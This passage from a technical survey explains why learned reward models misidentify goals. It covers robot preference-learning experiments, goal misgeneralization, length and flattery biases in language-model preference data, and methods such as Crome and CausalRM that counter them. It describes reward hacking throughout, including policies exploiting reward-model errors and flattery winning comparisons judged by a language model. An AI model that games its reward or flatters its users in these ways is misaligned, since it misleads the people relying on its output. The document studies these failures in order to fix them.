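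More data helped in some tasks. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 5.7% to 43.7% and then 60.3%. In Itch Scratching, it never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, the success rate rose from 4% to 10% and test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

### What makes the problem worse

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied at the joints. The reward model also received the joint angles, their speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy, and each one left in made it worse by a similar amount. Test accuracy also improved slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence that the distractors were irrelevant.

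Using a larger network for the reward model did not reliably help. Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, also with the largest dataset, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network.

Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge. One chose winners at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to the early part of a trajectory, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and one picked the wrong winner 10% of the time. Policies got much worse while test accuracy stayed high. The Bradley–Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, yet training on more of its comparisons seemed to make the policy worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

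Hiding a cause of the reward from the reward model did the most damage. When the reward model for Feeding could observe everything that mattered, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. This is far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, which suggests that the results vary a lot with the setup. When the reward model could not observe the food, the success rate fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the reward model's limited view rather than the policy's.

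In Itch Scratching, the reward model failed even though its inputs contained all the information it needed. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. More data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors did not solve the task. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened, but this input gave the model the combination of conditions it had failed to learn.

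### Closer to the truth in one place, farther in another

These failures make more sense once the learned and true rewards are compared on two sets of states: those in the training data and those the agent reached. Tien and colleagues used a measure called EPIC, which comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first removes certain differences that never change which policy is best. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions, and reports

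$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The table shows approximate correlations calculated from the published distances. Only rows from the same experiment can be compared, because agents in different experiments reach different states.

| Comparison | Learned reward | Correlation on training states | Correlation on states the agent reached |
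|---|---|---:|---:|
| Network size | Smaller network | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| | Larger network | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Labels in Feeding | Perfect | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| | Noisy | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Inputs in Feeding | Food visible | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| | Food hidden | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the training states, but unrelated to it on the states the agent reached. Noisy labels produced the same reversal, though the differences are small. When the food was hidden, the learned reward was already wrong on the training states. Comparing it with the true reward would have exposed the problem before any agent optimized it, but that comparison is possible only in simulations, where the true reward is known.

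The agent's distance from the training data is a less reliable warning. Tien and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those in the training data. Hiding the food raised the distance from 4.7 to 45.7, and distractors raised it from 8.6 to 18.7 in Itch Scratching. But distractors lowered the distance in Feeding, and in Reacher with the largest dataset it was slightly smaller with noisy labels than with perfect ones. An agent may have to depart from the training data to behave well, so distance alone does not distinguish a good policy from a bad one. In brief trials, neither penalizing this distance nor repeatedly retraining on the agent's own trajectories solved the problem.

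### How far the problem is causal

The term "causal confusion" fits some of these failures better than others. In the main experiment, the reward model received every variable that determined the true reward, and the true reward determined the labels. There was no hidden confounder, so Spencer and colleagues' argument about imitation applies here too. With enough comparisons covering every relevant state, a flexible model could have found the right reward. The recordings lacked some of these states, such as arms spinning fast without reaching anything. The argument doesn't apply to the hidden food, because no number of comparisons would show the model how much food was on the spoon.

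In Feeding, the model's main error was in how it used a relevant input, the distance between spoon and mouth. The true reward penalizes this distance, but the model penalized the *signed* distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Ten centimetres in front of the mouth, the true and learned penalties might both be 10. Ten centimetres behind it, the true penalty would still be 10, but the learned reward would give a bonus of 10. Most recorded trajectories approached from the front, where the two formulas agree. Removing inputs with no causal role did not help, because the error was in the formula for an input that does affect the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as an extremal failure, and recordings of the spoon behind the head would correct it.

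A downstream proxy, such as the water company's test result, fails because the agent breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. More records of the same kind would not prevent that. The spoon's position is a cause of the Feeding reward, and the arm's speed in Reacher is neither a cause nor an effect of its reward, so neither is a downstream proxy.

Goal misgeneralization can look similar from the outside. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations despite correct feedback during training. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When a partner that always chose a wrong order replaced the expert, the agent kept following the partner, even though it could observe the negative rewards it repeatedly received.

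The standard example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent has to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. The agent learned to run to the end of the level, and when the coin was elsewhere, it often ran past it. Placing the coin randomly in some training levels made this less common.

Scoring policies with the training reward can distinguish the two failures. In CoinRun, a policy that collects the coin would score higher than one that runs past it, so the policy is at fault. Tien and colleagues' learned rewards gave the bad policies higher scores, so the rewards were at fault. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a related check to a simulated mouse looking for cheese. It also scores each policy on a proxy goal not used in training, such as reaching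 the corner of the maze. Policies that missed the cheese still did well on the proxy, which suggests that they were competent but had learned the wrong goal. A system could have both problems if its reward is wrong and its policy misgeneralizes from that reward.

### Planted correlations

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks, each with a misleading cue. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water indicates success. Still water is a downstream proxy because reaching the goal makes the agent stop, which calms the water. But an agent can also calm the water by standing still anywhere else.

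With standard preference learning, the average return in the simplest water task was 12.9 over five runs. The standard deviation was high, at 8.2, because the same kind of data led to the right goal in some runs and to the cue in others. Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, picks the trajectories whose ranking would be most informative about the reward network, then ranks them all from best to worst. This raised the average to 18.1 and cut the standard deviation to 2.2. Picking informative pairs without the full ranking gave an average of 7.3. IMPEC also helped when a row of lava lay in the agent's path, but made little difference in a task that required finding the right door, where every method failed. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for IMPEC's advantage as not particularly strong.

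In these tasks, the recordings usually contain a few exceptions to the cue. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) removed the exceptions. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for picking up a cube, the larger cube was always red and the smaller one blue, and the test swapped the colours. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, adds a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". The table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair correctly when the task was to pick up the larger cube.

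| Input and training | Usual colours | Colours swapped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Object measurements, one task | 98.0% | 54.0% |
| Object measurements, two tasks | 95.3% | 60.0% |
| Object measurements, two tasks and reasons | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| Camera images, one task | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Camera images, two tasks | 87.0% | 16.7% |
| Camera images, two tasks and reasons | 98.0% | 70.7% |

A result well below 50% means the model mostly judged by colour. The second task used the opposite colours, but this helped little without reasons. A model that knows which task it is scoring can learn a separate colour rule for each. Increasing comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised swapped-colour accuracy from 57.3% to only 69.3% without reasons, and from 73.3% to 91.3% with them.

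ReCouPLe turns each reason into a vector and splits the network's representation of a trajectory into a part along that vector and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the choice, and one version also requires the remainder to score both trajectories equally. The method probably relies on several tasks that share a reason but differ in colour, because with only one task the network could still encode colour along the direction meant to represent size.

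With reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, the reward model still reached 78.3% accuracy when the colours were swapped. However, a program supplied all the reasons in these tests, and Hwang and colleagues note that people's reasons may be noisier. In another set of simulated tasks, they found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward model's accuracy outside its training conditions and the success of the resulting policy. Accuracy is therefore more informative when measured on pairs that break a suspected correlation, but this test is limited to correlations that someone already suspects.

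Corrections and demonstrations leave similar gaps. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that a robot cannot tell from demonstrations alone whether a person is indifferent to a feature, and proposes that the robot ask for a few extra demonstrations targeting the uncertain feature. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a simulated robot had to avoid a laptop that stood beside a harmless cup. None of four models learned from corrections to the robot's movement that only the laptop mattered. One of the four learned it from corrections that moved the laptop and left the robot's path unchanged.

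### Why low error does not ensure a low loss

*Regret* is the true reward lost by using one policy in place of the best one. Let J(π) be the true reward that policy π earns on average and Ĵ(π) its average learned reward. If π\* is the best policy and π̂ is the one the agent ends up with, the regret is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = [J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)] + [\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)] + [\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)]$$

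The middle bracket compares the learned rewards of the two policies, as Tien and colleagues do in their last check. If the agent's policy scores at least as high as the best policy under the learned reward, this bracket is zero or negative, and all the regret comes from errors in the learned reward for those two policies. A test set doesn't measure these errors unless its trajectories resemble those of the two policies.

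Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error for a given policy:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le C(\pi)\sqrt{L}$$

*L* is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. The coefficient *C* measures how far the policy's outcomes depart from that distribution. Each outcome has a ratio, which is its frequency under the policy divided by its frequency in training. *C* is the square root of the average squared ratio over the training distribution.

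Suppose a reward model is exact except for 1% of training outcomes, which it scores 1 instead of 0. Then *L* is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1. An agent that produces only those outcomes has a *C* of 10, so the bound is 1, which is also the actual error. If only one in a million training outcomes is faulty, the square root of *L* falls to 0.001, but *C* rises to 1,000 and the bound is still 1. So an agent that can seek out the faulty outcomes can turn the training error, however small, into the largest possible error. If the faulty outcomes never appear in training, *C* is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

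The same formula also shows when a low error protects people. If *C* stays below 10 and the square root of *L* is 0.01, the learned reward overstates the policy's value by at most 0.1. This bound is hard to apply in practice because comparisons between outcomes do not reveal *L* directly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies agents that are penalized for departing from their starting policy, and finds that the effect of errors in a proxy reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

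Another approach is to compare the reward functions themselves. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that the plain distance between two rewards can be a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far from the original but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* therefore removes all differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescales what is left and then measures the distance.

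The earlier EPIC measure gives an upper limit on regret for policies that are optimal under one of the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues define worst-case regret over all pairs of policies and prove that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on it, whereas *STARC* gives both. A small *STARC* distance therefore guarantees low worst-case regret, and a large one means that some optimization would go badly. Computing the distance requires the true reward and a model of how the environment responds to actions, so researchers can use it to compare learning methods in a simulator but not to certify a reward learned from people.

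### Accuracy is also a poor guide to learning speed

Training an agent with a reward model that ranks every outcome correctly can improve the true reward more slowly than training with a much less accurate one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, where they show that learning is slow when the agent's likely outputs receive almost equal rewards. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those rewards, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer. Tests on language models with up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. This failure differs from reward misidentification because a perfectly accurate reward model still scores the better outputs higher.

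Some reward errors do no harm, and a few help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that an agent can get stuck on mediocre outputs if it starts out much more likely to produce them than the best ones. A reward that scores the mediocre outputs too low can then speed up learning. Shang and colleagues built accuracy measures that weight each mistake by its likely harm. These usually predicted a language model's final performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

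They also prove that errors barely matter if they affect only outputs the agent is very unlikely to produce at the start. The spinning arm does not necessarily contradict this. Its behaviour was absent from the reward model's training data, but the theorem concerns the agent's initial behaviour, which may differ from the behaviour in that data. The guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer. For one choice of constants, the faulty outputs must start with a combined probability below about one in a million to keep the final policy within 1% of the one that the true reward would have produced. If training lasts twice as long, the limit drops to about one in 24 billion. The theorem also treats outputs as single choices, whereas an arm can build up speed step by step, with a slightly higher learned reward each time.

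## Human preference data for language models

A formula supplied the labels in the robot simulations, but for language models, people supply them by comparing answers, often to questions they wrote themselves. The way a company gathers these comparisons can introduce misleading correlations into the data before training begins.

### A comparison as a small experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each comparison like one patient's record in a medical trial. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. Each person has *potential outcomes*, the choices they would make for every possible prompt and pair of answers. Each record contains only one of these choices, but a company that wants to change its model's answers needs to know about the others, such as whether the same people would still have approved if the answers had been half as long.

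If preference data meet all three requirements described earlier, an analyst can estimate the unseen choices from the recorded ones. All three requirements can fail when users write the prompts they then judge.

*Consistency* fails when a person's choice depends on more than the prompt and the two answers. Someone with a broken boiler may prefer a blunt list of steps to a well-written explanation. The same person might choose the explanation if a researcher gave them the question as an exercise. The texts are identical in both cases, and the records omit the difference in the person's situation.

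*Unconfoundedness* fails when a hidden factor, such as medical expertise, influences both the texts people see and the choices they make. Suppose half of all users are experts, and experts write 90% of specialist questions. On these questions, 80% of experts and 20% of other users prefer the more technical answer. In the records, the technical answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of specialist comparisons. If a researcher assigned the questions at random, it would win 50%. The 74% figure stays accurate while the same people keep asking the same questions, but it becomes wrong when a hospital offers the model to its patients, only 20% of whom want the technical answer.

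If the company records each user's expertise to remove the confounding, *overlap* has to hold within each group, so users without expertise must sometimes ask specialist questions. If they never do, the data contain nothing about which answers to those questions they would prefer, and no statistical adjustment can supply that information.

People also differ in what they want, even when a researcher assigns the prompts at random. A single reward averages over these differences and can score an answer above one that most people prefer to it. Suppose 51% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but everyone prefers B to C, so B wins the most comparisons overall and a reward model fitted equally to all three pairs scores it highest. Without C in the data, A would come first. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a proof that this kind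 of averaging amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their total wins.

### When two qualities rarely come apart

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of weak overlap on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score, and used it to label pairs of answers. They trained the reward model on only the texts and the labels, varying the correlation between the two qualities in the training data. They then measured its accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

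| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on matching data would see accuracy fall by 1.7 points from the top row to the bottom. On test data with the correlation reversed, it falls by 6.7 points. The training correlation can't explain the whole difference between the columns, because they are already 4.8 points apart when it is 0. Pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better are probably harder to rank, since the two advantages partly cancel. But the difference grows to 9.8 points as the training correlation rises.

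People want both qualities in this experiment, and neither is spurious. The model goes wrong because it cannot reliably estimate how much each one counts. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary conditions. Unlimited data would in principle separate the two qualities even at 0.9, because the data still contain some exceptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe the loss as a statistical problem, much as Spencer and colleagues did for imitation.

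Their second experiment removed the overlap altogether. It used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people either asked for help and judged the answers on helpfulness, or tried to provoke harmful answers and judged them on harmlessness. An extended version adds artificial labels so that every pair of answers is labeled for both objectives. The researchers could then vary how often a user's objective matched the type of prompt, from always, as in the original dataset, down to half the time, as random assignment would produce.

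All three reward models received the user's objective. The simplest used it as an additional input. A *multihead* model computed one shared representation of the text and passed it to a separate scoring layer for each objective. An *adversarial* model added a network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, and training penalized the representation when the prediction was correct. This penalty was meant to remove information about the type of prompt while keeping the features that affect the verdict.

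When prompt type and objective always coincided in the training data, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched cases, such as judging how helpful an answer to a provocative prompt was. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose as mismatched cases were added to the training data. The multihead model then did much better than the simple one, and the adversary improved accuracy further, especially when mismatches were rare. A better design therefore helped the models learn from a few mismatched cases, but the models still needed those cases. The problem is harder in practice because ordinary records do not include the user's objective.

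### Why length, lists and flattery predict approval

Sometimes people want a particular feature in an answer, such as a numbered list that makes a recipe easier to follow. A feature can also accompany something they want, as longer answers are often more complete. And some features get people's approval without helping them. For example, someone who asks whether modern art is lazy may approve of an answer that agrees, whether or not it is good.

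Preferences also depend on the prompt. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that people want more conciseness in a summary than in creative writing. A model that learns one ideal length for every task will be wrong about both. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on the kind of request, and penalizing all long answers would also be a mistake.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested which features people want in answers. A language model edited answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models trained on a widely used collection of comparisons and three commercial language models also judged the same pairs.

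People mostly wanted lists, as the reward models did. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. People liked jargon less in the edited pairs, where it was the main difference, which suggests that technical answers in the training data had other merits. Across all five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's choices.

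Flattery is harder to classify. People and reward models each chose the flattering version about half the time, while the commercial judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. If people prefer to hear that they are right, flattery causes approval, and even a reward model free of confounding will reward it.

An editing model often changes more than the instruction asks for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by editing twice. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a positive tone and 0.5 for correct spelling. A positive film review full of typos scores 1. An editor that makes the review negative also fixes the typos, so the new version scores 0.5, and a positive tone appears to add only 0.5 points. If the editor then makes the negative version positive again, the result scores 1.5. The difference between the two edited versions is 1 point, which is the correct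 value for tone.

The double-edit correction works if the editor makes the same kinds of unrequested change in both directions, and if those changes affect the reward separately from the feature under study. Typo fixes probably meet the first condition. Length changes may not when the feature is helpfulness, since the editor could lengthen answers when making them more helpful and shorten them when making them less so, which would leave the effect of length in the estimate. Reber and colleagues found that, for leading reward models, simply comparing answers with and without a feature could give a substantially different result from the double edit.

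### Why more comparisons may not help

According to theoretical work that *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on, a model can keep relying on spurious features even with unlimited comparisons. This seems to conflict with the claim that unlimited data would separate truthfulness from following instructions. The two may both be true if the result depends on how well the model can detect the quality people want.

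Suppose approval depends only on how thorough an answer is. A reward model's estimate of thoroughness equals true thoroughness plus an independent error, and the answer's length equals thoroughness plus some other independent variation. If thoroughness, the error and the other variation each have a variance of 1, the best linear prediction of approval gives a weight of 1/3 to the estimate and 1/3 to length. Padding an answer by one unit of length then raises the reward by 1/3 without making the answer more thorough. More comparisons of the same kind don't fix this, because they only bring the learned weights closer to these values. A more accurate estimate of thoroughness does reduce the reliance on length. If the variance of the error falls to 0.1, the best weight on length falls to 1/12.

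Some developers reduce labelling work by generating every pair of answers with the same two language models and treating the stronger model's answer as the winner. Any consistent difference between the two models' answers then also predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that models trained on such pairs got better at favouring the winners, but their own answers did not improve as much. The paper argues that spurious features are less likely to emerge when the answers come from a larger and more varied pool of models.

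### Training on edited answers

Edited answers can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took losing answers that lacked one of their five features, rewrote them to include it, and still labelled them as losers. Retraining on these answers lowered the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The rate fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The new labels counted every feature against an answer, including lists, which people often like.

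Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts from the qualities people want and does not require a list of unwanted features. It has five steps:

1. A large language model lists the qualities that ought to decide the verdict, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. The language model rewrites answers, changing one quality at a time. An improved version of a weak answer should beat the original, and a worsened version of a strong answer should lose to it.
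3. The developers attach pairs of answers, both original and edited, to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so they label the pair a tie.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the developers keep those it gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. They train the final reward model on the original comparisons and the remaining new pairs.

For a tie, the training loss is

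$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} + \log \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}\right]$$

where *d* is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2 in either direction. Suppose a long answer and a short answer about volcanoes are both attached to a question about income tax. A model that still prefers the long one pays a penalty. It can therefore learn to ignore length without anyone having identified length as a problem.

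Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that hold quality fixed more directly. In one version, the editing model rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content but keeps the losing answer's style. These ties gave the best results on reWordBench, which tests whether harmless changes such as paraphrasing alter a reward model's ranking. Ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Adding any kind of tie worked better than using the edits from step 2 alone.

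The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, when they score each answer separately. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers written for other questions.

| Training method | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
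| Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety, and it does worse than RRM on difficult chat. Its lead is larger when the reward model reads both answers together, with averages of 87.8% for Crome, 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for standard training. In that setting, Crome also does better on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench. When a smaller, open editing model replaces Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome's average falls to 85.2%, still ahead of RRM.

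Adding many ties slows training, and labelling two answers a tie changes nothing if the model already gives them the same score. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties on which the current model's scores differ most. They tested this with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one task, a small language model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, only correlated with quality. The test reversed that correlation. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by score difference, compared with 74.6% with 500 chosen at random. When the misleading feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

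In both tasks, the researchers knew which features were spurious, so they could produce ties by swapping or deleting those features. Moya and colleagues leave open how to make reliable ties for natural text. Instead of calling a pair a tie, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels the usually favoured style as the loser, with a weight that cancels the average bias. This still leaves some bias if facts and style are correlated from pair to pair.

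### Learning the separation

Other methods change the reward model rather than the answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The reward depends only on the part labelled "causal". An adversary predicts people's choices from the other part, and training removes the information that makes those predictions accurate. Another component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, which prevents either from becoming empty. A penalty also limits how much information each part carries.

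In one test, researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones in the training data. They then added it to 30% of all answers in the test set, so it no longer predicted which answer won. Compared with results on clean data, accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue was 11.4 points lower for a standard reward model and 1.7 points lower for CausalRM.

The result is impressive, but the training objective doesn't identify causes. The adversary removes from the non-causal part anything that predicts approval. A phrase that opens most winning answers predicts approval, so the adversary pushes it towards the causal part. The limit on information works against this by discouraging cues that add little to the prediction. InfoRM, an earlier method with a similar limit but no split, lost 4.0 points in the same test, so the limit may account for much of the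 improvement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a model that must discover the relevant factors without labels for them may settle on spurious ones.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model more guidance about what should count, on the assumption that a good answer reflects what the prompt asked for. Its method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer alone. The decoder learns from four different answers to each prompt, so quirks of style should average out and leave what the answers share, which should reflect the prompt. The reconstruction error is then used in training the reward model. By the paper's derivation, the trained model's reward equals the ordinary reward minus a multiple of this error.

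On its own, the decoder favoured an original answer over a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It was no better than chance at picking the answer people had preferred, so it carries different information from the human labels. On RewardBench, adding the error raised the overall accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 83.2% to 86.8%, while RRM reached 85.9%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, CARP scored slightly lower than RRM, at 74.5% compared with 75.5%.

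The assumption fails when a good answer should depart from the request. A refusal to help with something dangerous can look off-topic. CARP lowered accuracy on safety from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one, even though Lu and colleagues switched the signal off in extreme cases. They also warn that CARP may favour answers that are on topic but false. An answer that repeated the question might score well too, since a decoder could easily reconstruct the prompt from it. Flattery often depends on an opinion stated in the prompt, so it does not always average out as a quirk of style would.

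### What the edits leave out

All of these methods need an assumption about which features matter. In Crome, that assumption comes from the language model that lists the qualities. If the list omits a quality, such as admitting uncertainty, no edited pair will train the reward model to score it higher. The original comparisons may still do this, but they keep their old correlations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the general point that omitting any factor that affects the reward will bias the estimates for the rest.

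The ties with unrelated questions add a different risk, because some qualities matter whatever the question. A polite answer and an insulting one may be equally useless for a question about tax, but people would still prefer the polite one, even though the pair is labelled a tie. The reward model might also learn to ignore length only when an answer is off-topic, just as Hwang and colleagues' robot could learn a separate colour rule for each task. The results on reWordBench suggest that Crome's training at least partly carries over to relevant answers.

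Srivastava and colleagues accept that their edits may change unwanted features along with the intended quality. If an editor makes answers longer whenever it makes them clearer, the edited pairs will reward length too. The ties are meant to counter this by including the same edited answers under an unrelated question. As another safeguard, edited answers in Crome win some comparisons and lose others. In the retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the edited answer always lost, so the reward model could have learned to penalize traces of the editor's style as well as jargon or vagueness.

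An edit can only break correlations that involve the features it changes. Twenty binary features have more than a million combinations, and real texts have far more features. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimization moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score, as happened with the robot arm that earned reward by spinning. A benchmark of ordinary answers will contain few of these rare outputs.

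A reward model can also rank answers correctly for bad reasons. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out a justification before they choose. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model gave unsound justifications for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model from a different family. Counting correct verdicts would not reveal this unsound reasoning, which a policy could exploit.

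The best evidence therefore comes from what happens after a policy has optimized the reward. Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome by having a language model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With 32 answers per prompt, Crome's choice beat the standard reward model's choice 44.8% of the time and lost 21.9%, as judged by GPT-4. Lu and colleagues tested CARP the same way with eight answers. In a comparison that adjusts for length, its choices won 49.9% of the time against GPT-4's own answers, up from 48.3%, and were slightly shorter. Both tests used the reward model only to choose among answers from an unchanged language model, which is a much less demanding test of a reward than training a policy to maximize it.

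Yang and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers are easy to check. The table also includes GoalRM, which learns representations of the goal without separating causal factors from non-causal ones. "Familiar" problems come from the sources used in training, and "new" ones come from five other datasets.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy, familiar | Correct answers after training, familiar | Correct answers after training, new |
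|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM ranked answers almost as well as the standard reward model, but the policy trained on it got far fewer problems right than before training. The reward InfoRM predicted and the policy's true accuracy diverged as training went on. CausalRM did best, though GoalRM, which has no causal split, achieved about three quarters of CausalRM's improvement over the standard reward model.

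Open-ended dialogue has no answer key, so another language model, Qwen3-Max, judged the responses. The policy trained with CausalRM won 54.8% of comparisons against the one trained with a standard reward model and lost 12.1%. The commercial judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattering answers far more often than people did. If Qwen3-Max has the same weakness, a policy could win some of these comparisons by flattering the user.

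## Collecting data by intervention

Editing an answer to change one feature is a small experiment on a text. Developers can also experiment by varying an agent's actions, its surroundings or the questions they ask people. They can use these experiments to answer questions that they couldn't answer with any number of recordings.

Suppose the developers of a health app want to help people sleep, but the app can only measure and encourage exercise. A survey of 1,000 people gives these counts:

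| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exercise | 400 | 100 |
| Do not exercise | 100 | 400 |

Exercise may improve sleep, good sleep may give people the energy to exercise, or a light workload may help with both. With suitable probabilities, each explanation predicts exactly these counts, so a larger survey would not help the developers choose. Causal models that predict the same observations are *observationally equivalent*. They can still disagree about experiments:

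| Explanation | Share who sleep well if everyone has to exercise | Share who exercise if something makes everyone sleep well |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exercise improves sleep | 80% | 50% |
| Good sleep leads to exercise | 50% | 80% |
| A light workload leads to both | 50% | 50% |

The developers need only the experiment on exercise. If 80% of people assigned to exercise sleep well, encouraging exercise works. If only 50% do, it doesn't. In that case, the developers don't need to know which of the other two explanations is right.

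### What an adaptable agent has to know

An agent that copes with enough different interventions must have learned which explanation is correct. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this claim by recovering the causal model from the agent's choices.

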